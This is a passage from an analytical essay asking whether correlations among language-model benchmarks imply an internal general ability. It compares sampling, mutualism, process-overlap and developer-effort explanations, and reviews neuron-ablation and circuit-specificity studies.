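For example, with 1,000 elements, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 250 will share about 160 of them. Their correlation is 160 / √(640 × 250) = 0.4, the product of the loadings 0.8 and 0.5. A third test that uses 360 elements has a loading of 0.6, so it correlates with the first two at 0.48 and 0.30. A factor model will fit these scores perfectly, although there is no general ability behind them.

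Sampling also explains why different batteries agree. If two batteries each contain 20 tests, and every test uses a random half of the elements, people's total scores on the two batteries will correlate at 0.95 because each battery draws on almost all of the elements. Agreement between batteries is therefore not good evidence for a common cause.

When every test uses the same fraction p, the formula reduces to r = p. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 between language-model benchmarks, each benchmark would have to use about 73% of the elements that vary between models, compared with about half for human tests. Even subjects as different as mathematics and law would then share a lot of elements. But only about 2% of the elements would matter for all 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests, since 0.73 to the 12th power is about 0.02.

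In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a version in which tests also have elements of their own. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and made up 11 tests. Each test used a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities, plus up to 500 that no other test used. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. Yet a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test gave no reason to look for a second factor. The average over a thousand such runs was lower, at 29%.

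This clean fit is also a weakness, because real test batteries need narrower factors as well as a general one, and so did Ilić and Gignac's benchmarks. Shalizi calls the too-strong general factor the biggest problem with Thomson's model, and suspects that less uniform sampling would fix it. For instance, if two mathematics tests drew mostly on the same part of the pool, they would correlate more strongly with each other than with a reading test.

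Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three other objections to sampling theory, which van der Maas and colleagues summarize. First, some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although a narrow test should use few elements. Second, searching a picture and searching one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forward and repeating them backward correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas sampling theory predicts more widespread harm. The third objection is more serious because doctors can observe the effects of brain damage, while the first two depend on guesses about which elements a test uses.

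Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson only divided general ability into small parts, because an element that can add points on any kind of test is already a small general ability, and the fraction of elements a test uses is another name for its loading. Tredoux also doubts that minds could work this way, because the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so adding independent elements would not help unless something coordinated them.

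Tredoux is right that the formula depends on elements that are useful in many tests. But a general ability made up of separate elements behaves differently from a single ability. Two people can have the same total with different elements, and losing a few elements would not lower performance on every test.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, and a later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to fit it to test scores. The later paper concludes that the sampling model and the common-cause model are statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about the brain. Shalizi's notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a possible way to tell them apart. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with fewer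 dimensions than the number of tests, while a large pool of abilities imposes no such limit. Random error pushes actual scores off the surface in either case, and Shalizi does not develop the idea.

In a language model, the elements might be facts, associations between words, and small procedures such as carrying a digit or matching a bracket. Neurons or circuits (sets of neurons or other components that matter causally for a task) would encode them. A better model would have learned more elements, or learned them more reliably. Different tasks would share many elements, even though no single element was general.

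How easily a developer could remove one ability then depends on how the tests' elements overlap, which can't be worked out from the correlations alone. If 12 tests each use a random 73% of one pool, their correlations will be 0.73 and fewer than one in a million of a test's elements will be unused by the other 11, so removing the ability would damage many others. But the correlations would also be 0.73 if 73% of each test's elements were a core shared by all the tests and the other 27% were used by that test alone. The core would then behave much like Spearman's common cause, and a developer could remove one test's 27% without harming the other abilities.

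### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues use lakes as an analogy. Suppose a biologist finds that lakes that do well on one measure, such as water quality or the variety of plants or animals, do well on all of them. Clear water may help plants, plants may shelter fish, and each improvement may support the others. The biologist could then explain the pattern without assuming a hidden "lake quality" that causes the rest.

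Their theory, mutualism, applies the same idea to children's development. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow. For each ability i, the growth equation is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j.

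- xᵢ is the current level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, because of limits such as the size of the brain system behind it.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. It is the same for everyone, while a, K and the starting levels differ from person to person.

The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve: growth speeds up while the ability is small and stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The second term adds extra growth for every other ability that has already developed. Growth stops when

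xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so the final level is the ability's own limit plus the help it receives. The speed of growth and the starting level do not affect it.

In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people had 16 abilities each, with independent limits averaging 3 and every M set to 0.05. An average ability x then satisfies x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times the limit it would have had alone. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When the researchers set every M to zero, the correlations disappeared.

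No common cause varies between these people. Someone with a high limit on memory gains somewhat in every other ability, and so does someone with a high limit on language. The two may end up with the same general-factor score for different reasons. The result held when some of the M values were negative, meaning that some abilities hindered others. Making M larger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02) produced four narrower factors under a general one, as in human data.

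The correlations are very sensitive to M. For 16 abilities, the equations give an average correlation of 0.5 when M is 0.05 and 0.73 when M is 0.056. Above about 0.067, the abilities strengthen one another so much that they never stop growing. Small differences in how much abilities help one another could therefore explain the gap between people and language models.

One objection is that the theory is too flexible. With sixteen abilities, M has 240 values, and a theory with that many free numbers can fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that researchers can limit M with experiments, for instance by testing whether a change in short-term memory affects arithmetic. The simplest version of their theory also uses the same value for all 240.

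The evidence about development gives mutualism mixed support. The theory fits the finding that test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18. It also implies that the general factor should strengthen as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a weak increase up to about age 10, much or all of which came from differences in the number of subtests. This counts against mutualism, but not decisively. In one of van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, with M at 0.065, the general factor reached full strength before the abilities had grown much. In a child, that could be before age 2.5, the youngest age tested.

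Mutualism explains the effects of brain damage better than sampling does. One ability may depend on another only while it is developing. For example, a learner relies on short-term memory when acquiring a skill, but much less once the skill is automatic. Damage to short-term memory could then leave the skill intact, even though the two correlate strongly across people.

In a language model, growth would correspond to training. K would depend on how much text about a subject the model is trained on and how much room it has to store what it learns. M would be how much one skill speeds up the learning of another, as when learning to follow the structure of computer code makes logical argument easier to learn. Some values of M could be negative, since subjects may compete for the same room.

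The simulation gives a rough idea of what this would mean for a developer. If training raises the limit on one ability, each of the other 15 gains about a sixth as much as that ability does. If one ability never develops, the average level of the others falls from 12 to 10. Removing that ability after training might not harm the others, because they have already benefited from it.

### A few processes that limit many tasks

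Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, but they do not think the overlap is random. Tests of many kinds use executive attention, a group of processes that keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and suppress obvious but wrong answers. Verbal tests also share verbal processes with one another, and spatial tests share spatial ones. Unlike Thomson's original model, this gives a general factor with narrower factors below it.

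Their other departure from Thomson is that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, use this equation for the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(G − d₁)) × 1/(1 + e^−(S − d₂)).

G is the person's level on the executive processes that the question uses, and d₁ is how much the question demands of those processes. S and d₂ are the corresponding values for the specific processes, such as verbal ones. Each fraction is the chance of meeting one of the two demands, and the person has to meet both.

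Someone who exceeds both demands by 2 has a chance of 0.88 × 0.88, or 78%. Someone who falls short of the executive demand by 2 but exceeds the verbal demand by 6 has a chance of 0.12 × 0.998, or 12%, and more verbal ability can't raise it above that. If the two abilities could make up for each other, the surplus of 6 would outweigh the shortfall of 2, and the chance would be 98%. Within one area, strengths do add up, so a strong verbal process can make up for a weak one.

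Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for fluid reasoning. Each question used about 20 processes, of which about six were executive on verbal and spatial tests and about 14 on fluid reasoning tests. A model with a general factor above three narrower ones fitted the scores well, and fluid reasoning had the highest loading on the general factor. Three further tests measured different executive processes. These tests did not correlate with one another, but each accounted for about 16% of the variance in the general factor. The simulation shows that several independent processes can together look like a single general ability.

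Real data have supported the theory less well. When Conway and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier studies, with 1,422 participants, only one measure of executive function accounted for any variance in general intelligence that the others did not. They mainly blame the earlier studies' methods, since no real task measures only one process. They may be right, but the theory's most distinctive prediction still lacks support.

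Critics also question whether the processes exist in the form the theory needs. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to the 2016 article, discusses whether processes that psychologists infer from test scores correspond to anything in the brain, and whether they can explain differences in intelligence. Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory treated executive attention as a black box, but say they did this deliberately because researchers do not agree on what the executive processes are.

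Following instructions, finding the relevant information in the text and keeping track of intermediate results are plausible bottlenecks for a language model, because almost every benchmark question requires them. A model that can recall a great deal of chemistry will still fail a long chemistry problem if it loses track of a number halfway through. On this account, weaker models do badly on many tests because a few such processes fail often, and improving one of them would raise scores in many subjects.

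A tester could also observe a difference between the bottleneck and a single common cause. Once a model attends to instructions reliably, further improvement in that attention will hardly change its scores, and some other process will become the limit. In the equation, raising G from 2 below the demand to 2 above it raises the first fraction from 0.12 to 0.88, but raising G by another 4 adds only 0.12.

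### Developers who work on every ability at once

One possible explanation of the correlation applies to language models but not to people. Companies design models to do well on a list of tests. A company with more money, researchers and data can improve its model's mathematics, coding and medical knowledge separately, and the model will then beat a poorer company's model on all three.

The algebra is that of a one-factor model:

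score = loading × developer's effort + test-specific part.

If effort accounts for 73% of the variance in every test, the tests will correlate at 0.73. The company's budget and skill would then explain the correlation, even if nothing inside the model connects mathematics with medicine.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and that ability is the only thing a developer can improve. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

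AI has at times resembled each of them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary text from the web, but outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI takes the small Claude component in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on software agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in how heavily developers spend on specialized training data for particular industries, which they would not need if every improvement spread to all tasks. But developers might buy such data even if it did help with other tasks, so the spending is not conclusive either.

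A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has worked on. Scores on it should follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Such a skill is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual skills look more independent than they are.

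The two worlds are extremes, and three of the psychologists' theories fall between them. Under sampling, mutualism and process overlap, work on one skill can help others to some degree, without a single ability that governs everything. Developers' separate efforts could contribute to the correlations alongside any of these mechanisms. Krakauer notes that companies optimize their models for known benchmarks and train them on overlapping text, and both practices can raise correlations regardless of the models' internal structure.

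In a purely contingent world, a developer has to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Models could still improve on all of them as long as companies kept paying, so broad progress is not evidence of a deep common ability.

### What each explanation predicts

Three interventions would help to separate these explanations: ablation, training on one skill, and selective removal (making a model unable to do one thing while leaving its other abilities intact). No single intervention is enough. If an ablation hurts performance on nearly every task, the damaged part could be a common cause or one of several bottlenecks. If abilities fail separately, they may have helped one another during training or never been related. Training one skill from an early stage and measuring the others would distinguish those last two cases.

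Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account of human intelligence may need elements of several theories, and the same could be true of language models. The predictions below are for each explanation on its own.

| Explanation | Ablation in a finished model | Training on one skill | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single common cause | Damage to the cause lowers nearly every ability, especially those with high loadings. Other damage affects one task. | Other skills improve only if the training strengthens the cause, and then nearly all of them do. | Works only on the part of a skill that does not depend on the cause. |
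| Sampling | Damage to a few elements causes small losses on many tasks. No small part is vital to all of them. | Other skills improve in proportion to the elements they share with the trained one. | Harms other skills when the overlap is large, unless the skill has many elements of its own. |
| Mutualism | Abilities can fail separately, even if they correlate strongly across models. | Other skills improve modestly, and only as they continue to learn. | Does little harm after training, but preventing a skill from developing weakens the others. |
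| Process overlap | Damage to a limiting process lowers many abilities, and other strengths cannot compensate. Damage to a specific process affects one area. | A specific skill helps little outside its area. Improving a limiting process helps widely until something else becomes the limit. | Works through the skill's specific processes, but not through the shared ones. |
| Developers' separate work | Abilities fail separately. | Other skills do not improve. | Does little harm at any stage. |

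## From differences between models to structure inside one model

Strong correlations between benchmarks make it tempting to think that better models contain more of some one thing. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps:

1. Scores on different tests correlate positively across models.
2. A single cause is the best explanation for those correlations.
3. The cause lies inside each model.
4. Researchers can find the cause and change it.

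If all four are true, models have an internal general factor. But each step could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

### Objections to each step

The correlations are the best-supported part of the argument. A skeptic can still attribute them to the sample, because leaderboards mix small old models with large new ones, but scores still correlate strongly after researchers remove the effect of release date.

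The claim that the general factor has a single cause is weaker. Sampling, mutualism, process overlap and developers' separate work on each skill can all produce a large general factor without a single cause. Defenders can answer that a single cause is simpler, but simplicity is a weak reason to choose between explanations that fit the scores equally well. They can also answer that at least one broad cause certainly exists, since larger models with more training do better at nearly everything. But the number of parameters leaves most of the variance in general-factor scores unexplained.

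Even if there is a single cause, it may lie outside the models, such as the length of a model's training or the size of its developer's budget. Such causes affect a test score only through the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But their effects need not be concentrated in one part of the model, because longer training could slightly improve many unrelated skills.

Finally, a model can have a real internal property that is not a removable part. Blur in a photograph, for example, degrades the whole image and can't be removed by cutting out one patch. If general ability is like this, ablation will never find it, although further training might still improve it. A failed search for a general component would therefore be evidence only against a general factor with a particular location.

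### Why a factor need not describe any individual

People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But any of them would make more errors if forced to type faster. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses this example to show that a pattern across people can be the reverse of the pattern within each person.

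Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden drew the same distinction for people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They accept that differences on a factor may cause differences in test scores between people, but deny that this explains how any one person answers a question. In their example, Einstein continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 by looking at the numbers, holding them in working memory, trying out rules, noticing that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writing 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. Two people with the same general-factor score can also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets a series of patterns and the other because he cannot picture a rotated shape.

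They contrast intelligence with height. A tall person can reach a high shelf, and so can a shorter person in platform shoes, so a height difference between two people has the same effect as a change in one person's height. Intelligence might work this way too, but researchers would have to show that it does, and they cannot do so by testing many people once.

Borsboom and Dolan give an example of a common cause that is not a mechanism in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006). Birth weight may affect health, athletic ability and the chance of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a factor analysis of those outcomes might still reveal differences in birth weight. But it would be wrong to conclude that a birth-weight mechanism operates inside each adult. Even Jensen, who defended the general factor, made a similar distinction. In a passage they quote, he says that the factor "could never have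 been discovered with N = 1", meaning by studying one person.

In 2004, Peter Molenaar set out the conditions under which results about a population do apply to its members. Together they are called ergodicity. As Borsboom and Haslbeck explain, the same statistical model must describe everyone, and nobody's scores may have a trend over time. Molenaar and his colleagues also simulated people who broke the first condition. One person's scores varied over time along one factor, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, but it was wrong for most of the individuals. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) report a similar mismatch among real test-takers in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*.

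Language models violate both conditions. They differ in design and training data, and their scores rise during training. Tracking one model through training would not show whether it has a general factor either. Its scores in law and chemistry would correlate over time simply because both were improving.

Comparisons between individuals are still informative. Researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, even though cancer develops inside individual people. Borsboom and Haslbeck conclude that patterns across people narrow down the theories about individuals but don't single one out. Similarly, the positive manifold counts against a theory on which every gain a model makes in mathematics comes with an equal loss in law, but it is consistent with many other theories.

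Weinberger's deeper objection, raised in 2015, was that whatever causes something in a population must also cause it in at least some individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that a position on a factor is only a rank. If John has a general-factor score of 1, he is above 84% of the population. His score would drop to 0 if he fell to the population average, or if the average rose to his level. Similarly, a cyclist who won a race would have come second if someone else had ridden faster.

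Borsboom's reply is consistent, though he himself calls the purely between-people reading unsatisfying and says that a search for "genes for intelligence" would hardly make sense under it. The reply is also of little use to a developer. Deleting the best models from a leaderboard raises the rank of the rest, but it doesn't help any of them answer more questions correctly. To improve a model's answers, a developer has to change something about the model or the way it runs, so Weinberger is right about the gains that matter in practice. But the same internal change need not explain the gains in every model.

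### Modular models with a perfect general factor

Suppose a company builds each of its models from three modules, one for mathematics, one for law and one for chemistry. The modules share no neurons, and a label on each question determines which module answers it. The models differ only in training time, which is the same for every module within a model. Each tenfold increase in training time adds 20 points in mathematics, 10 in law and 15 in chemistry.

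| Model | Hours per module | Mathematics | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 100 | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 1,000 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| D | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 75% |

Every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. A model's mathematics score predicts its law score without error. Yet if the company deletes model C's mathematics module, the model still gets 70% in law and 60% in chemistry. If the company trains only model B's mathematics module for another 900 hours, its mathematics score rises to 60% and its other scores stay the same. Adding random variation to the training of each module could lower the correlations to any chosen figure, including the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found.

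Models can also share a component that every task depends on without having a general factor. Suppose all the models have the same reading module, which every question must pass through, and the company trains the subject modules for unrelated lengths of time. Deleting the reading module would ruin every score. But the scores would not correlate across models, because a module that is the same in every model cannot make one model better than another. The company could even raise all of one model's scores by improving its reading module, although the original models had no general factor.

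Nobody trains ordinary language models this way. Developers train one network on a mixture of subjects, so it would be surprising if the subjects shared nothing inside it. The correlations add little to this reason for expecting sharing, because they could be just as strong if the subjects shared nothing.

Krakauer proposes another way to tell a mechanism from a statistical pattern. He argues that if the same tests cluster together in every period after the general factor is removed, the clusters reflect how the models compute. On a set of four tests, four of the six residual correlations had the same sign in two successive periods. But modular models could also produce a stable cluster, for example if a company always gave mathematics and chemistry extra training together. All four stable correlations are also negative, and removing the first component tends to produce negative correlations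 by itself.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The modular models have a common cause but no shared parts, so claims about common causes and claims about shared parts need separate evidence. The claim that one change to a model can raise or lower many abilities together also needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause: something that differs between models, such as scale, affects nearly all their scores | Models that differ only in scale differ on nearly every test, and correlations weaken among models of equal scale | Correlations are just as strong among models of equal scale |
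| Shared parts: many different tasks use the same components | Ablating the components that matter for one task harms other tasks more than ablating equally many random components | Ablation can destroy each task while sparing the others |
| Common lever: a single change to one model raises or lowers its performance on many tasks together | One change moves many scores, including scores on tasks unlike those used to find it | Changes that move one score leave the others alone |

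The evidence against scale as a common cause would not rule out other common causes, such as the quality of the training data. Likewise, a failed attempt to improve many abilities is evidence only against the change that researchers tried.

None of these claims alone is enough to establish an internal general factor, because the internal property must also differ between models and account for the correlations between their test scores. This gives two predictions. First, if researchers could measure the property and compare only models with the same amount of it, most of the correlation between tests should disappear. Second, changing the property in one model should affect each test in proportion to its loading. Lowering the factor by one standard deviation should lower the score on a test with a loading of 0.94 by 0.94 standard deviations, and on a test with a loading of 0.77 by 0.77. A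 change that lowered every score by the same amount, or reduced them all to zero, would not match this prediction.

### Neurons whose loss ruins every task

A few neurons in a language model can be essential to everything it does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable a model. They added random noise to a short text and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. They then set the top neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so higher is worse.

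In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, silencing only three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,400. The model's scores on seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, all fell to zero. (The rise of 20 orders of magnitude mentioned in the abstract occurred in a different model, Gemma-7B.) Silencing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by the size of their activity increased perplexity only modestly.

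The collapse is also sudden. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Silencing any three of them leaves perplexity no higher than 25, but silencing all four raises it to 1.6 million.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different method to find what they call keystone neurons. They gave models four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a question in another language, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. They found 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they repeated the search with different prompts, they found mostly the same neurons.

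Both papers use "neuron" more broadly than usual. Ji and colleagues count every row or column of a model's weight matrices, including those in attention heads, which gives about 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The figures in Qin and colleagues' paper imply about 226 million for Llama-3-8B, which has the same design. The two papers' tiny percentages are therefore not comparable.

Ji and colleagues compared the keystone neurons with several controls. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on MMLU, competition mathematics (MATH500), grade-school mathematics in several languages (MGSM) and programming (EvalPlus).

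| Neurons silenced | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| 90 neurons with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| 8,576 random neurons | 57.9% | 22.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These controls show that the collapse depends on which neurons the researchers silence, and that large weights alone do not explain it. The large-weight control did more damage in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where MMLU fell from 75.7% to 45.2% and MATH500 from 74.8% to 10.8%, but even there neither score fell to zero.

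MMLU questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. A model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving recognizable answers. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the keystone neurons also reduced all four scores to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model could still predict the next word of existing text fairly well, but it could not produce a usable answer. Small errors at each word may have built up as it wrote.

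A part of a model can be necessary for every task without being the source of general ability. If you remove a computer's power supply, every program stops. But two computers with working power supplies can differ greatly in speed, and a larger power supply would not make the slower one faster. To explain the general factor, a part has to differ between working models in a way that makes some of them better than others.

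The number of critical neurons does not seem to vary in this way. In the Qwen2.5 family, Qin and colleagues found three in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, 45 in the 32-billion model and three in the 72-billion model. But a count is a crude measure, and stronger models might have critical neurons that work better.

When Ji and colleagues replaced the activity of each keystone neuron with its average, the scores still fell to zero, so the model depends on how that activity changes from word to word. This makes the comparison with a power supply imperfect too, because a power supply delivers a steady voltage. A telephone cable may be a closer comparison. Cutting the cable ends every call it carries, but the cable does not determine what the callers know.

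### Graded damage, and improvement as well as harm

In people, brain damage can weaken reasoning without removing every ability at once. The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Woolgar and colleagues (2010) found that patients with brain lesions lost fluid intelligence in proportion to the damage to this network, while damage elsewhere did not predict the loss. A patient with a small lesion in the network reasons somewhat less well.

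An internal general factor should behave more like this network than like the critical neurons. Models differ by degrees, with one scoring 60% on a test and another 70%. If a part explains such differences, changing it partially should change performance partially. The critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct don't behave this way, since losing three of the four has little effect but losing all four is catastrophic.

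But a graded effect alone is not enough to identify a general-capability structure. Silencing 8,576 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lowered all four scores part of the way, as widespread damage to almost any machine would. Woolgar and colleagues' result is informative because they compared it with the effects of damage elsewhere in the brain. An ablation study needs the same control, to test whether graded damage to the proposed structure harms many tasks more than an equal amount of damage elsewhere in the model.

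Lesions can show only that damaging a structure reduces performance. A general factor also has to explain why some models are better than average, so some change to the structure should improve many abilities. Ji and colleagues tried multiplying the output of the keystone neurons by different amounts in two Qwen2.5 models. Performance fluctuated slightly when the output was near its normal level and fell steeply when they raised or lowered it further. The neurons already seem to be near their best setting, so increasing their overall output would not give developers a more capable model.

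Retraining the keystone neurons gave more promising results. Ji and colleagues trained only these neurons' weights in two models, using 10,000 mathematics problems, and compared this with training every weight.

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Before training | All weights trained | Only keystone weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 41.1% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| MGSM | 32.2% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
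| EvalPlus | 24.6% | 33.1% | 33.9% |

Every score rose, including programming, although the training problems were all mathematical. But training every weight produced most of the same gains, so much of the improvement may come from the problems rather than the choice of neurons. Training an equally small random set of weights would be a better comparison. The improvement was also much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where training only the keystone neurons raised MATH500 from 49.6% to 51.2% and programming from 53.2% to 55.0%, while MMLU fell from 70.9% to 69.8%.

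## Evidence that different tasks use the same parts of a model

Ablation can show whether mathematics and law depend on the same parts of a model. If a researcher finds that they do, there are still three possible explanations:

- The tasks share an algorithm, such as a procedure for finding the relevant fact in a passage.
- They share plumbing, meaning operations that a model needs to produce any sensible text at all.
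- The unit of measurement is too coarse. One MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, and two tasks could use entirely different ones. A researcher who switches off whole blocks would still count the block as shared.

A shared algorithm would be the best candidate for an internal general factor, since plumbing might work equally well in every capable model.

### How researchers find a circuit

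In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", working out which of two named people receives an object, answering a question about the colors of objects in a passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

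The search starts with a pair of prompts, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =" and a corrupted version with different numbers and a different answer. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one component's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt. If the correct answer becomes much less likely, the component was carrying information that the model needed.

Doing this separately for hundreds of thousands of neurons would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated each effect:

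score = (activity on the corrupted prompt − activity on the original) × sensitivity.

Sensitivity is how much a slight change in the component's activity would change the log-probability of the correct answer. They calculated it in two ways. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages it over five points between the two prompts, because sensitivity at a single point can be near zero even for an important component. RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified calculation that traces the answer back through the layers while keeping total credit constant from one layer to the next.

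For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They repeated the procedure with neurons instead of components.

Component circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 89% of the components that mattered for one example were in the task's circuit under EAP-IG, and 78% under RelP. For neuron circuits, the figures were only 4% and 5%. So most of the neurons that help a model add 47 and 63 are not in its addition circuit, because they do not matter for most other sums.

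### The specificity gap

To find out whether a circuit serves one task in particular, Li and Subramani compared it with the circuits for the other five. For task A,

specificity gap = drop in A from ablating A's own circuit − average drop in A from ablating the other five circuits.

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 70 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 65 points on average. The gap is 5 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the others. The table gives each model's average gap over the six tasks, in percentage points.

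| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With components, ablating another task's circuit does almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. The RelP average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. With neurons, ablating the task's own circuit does far more harm than ablating another task's. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activity with its average instead of zero, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

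The near-zero gaps for components are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem, because the EAP-IG circuits are large. In Gemma 2 2B, they contain 19 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many blocks would ruin almost any ability, whichever task the circuit came from. Smaller circuits are a fairer test. When circuits included only the top 5% of components, most gaps were still close to zero, but with the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

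RelP's component circuits have a different weakness. Ablating one lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix, but the difference was only 11% of the original accuracy. If ablating either of two circuits does little more damage than ablating a random set, the two ablations will naturally do similar damage.

Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components, using only components that mattered in every example. For the other five tasks, disabling the shared components did the most damage. For addition, disabling the unshared components did more, reducing the model's accuracy by 95% at addition and by only 25% at other tasks. This suggests that at least one ability depends heavily on components of its own.

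The neuron results fit the explanation that components are too coarse a unit. The neuron circuits barely overlapped for any pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. But low overlap is weak evidence that tasks use separate parts of the model, since even two examples of the same task have few important neurons in common. The gaps of 27 to 29 points are better evidence because they come from damaging the model.

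But the separation between tasks was incomplete. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neurons reduced accuracy on four of the tasks by 26 to 31%. Ablating a task's own neurons eliminated accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55 to 72% on the other three. Ablating the neuron circuit for the task about named people had no effect on that task. In a follow-up, Li and Subramani used features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network learns to pick out. They concluded that the features common to all the examples represent the sentence template, while those that select the right name differ between examples.

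In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, features were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. Features should have been both specific and consistent if neurons were simply too small a unit and features the natural one.

### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen of them are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks. If each circuit had the same number of MLP blocks but they were chosen at random, only about three would appear in all six.

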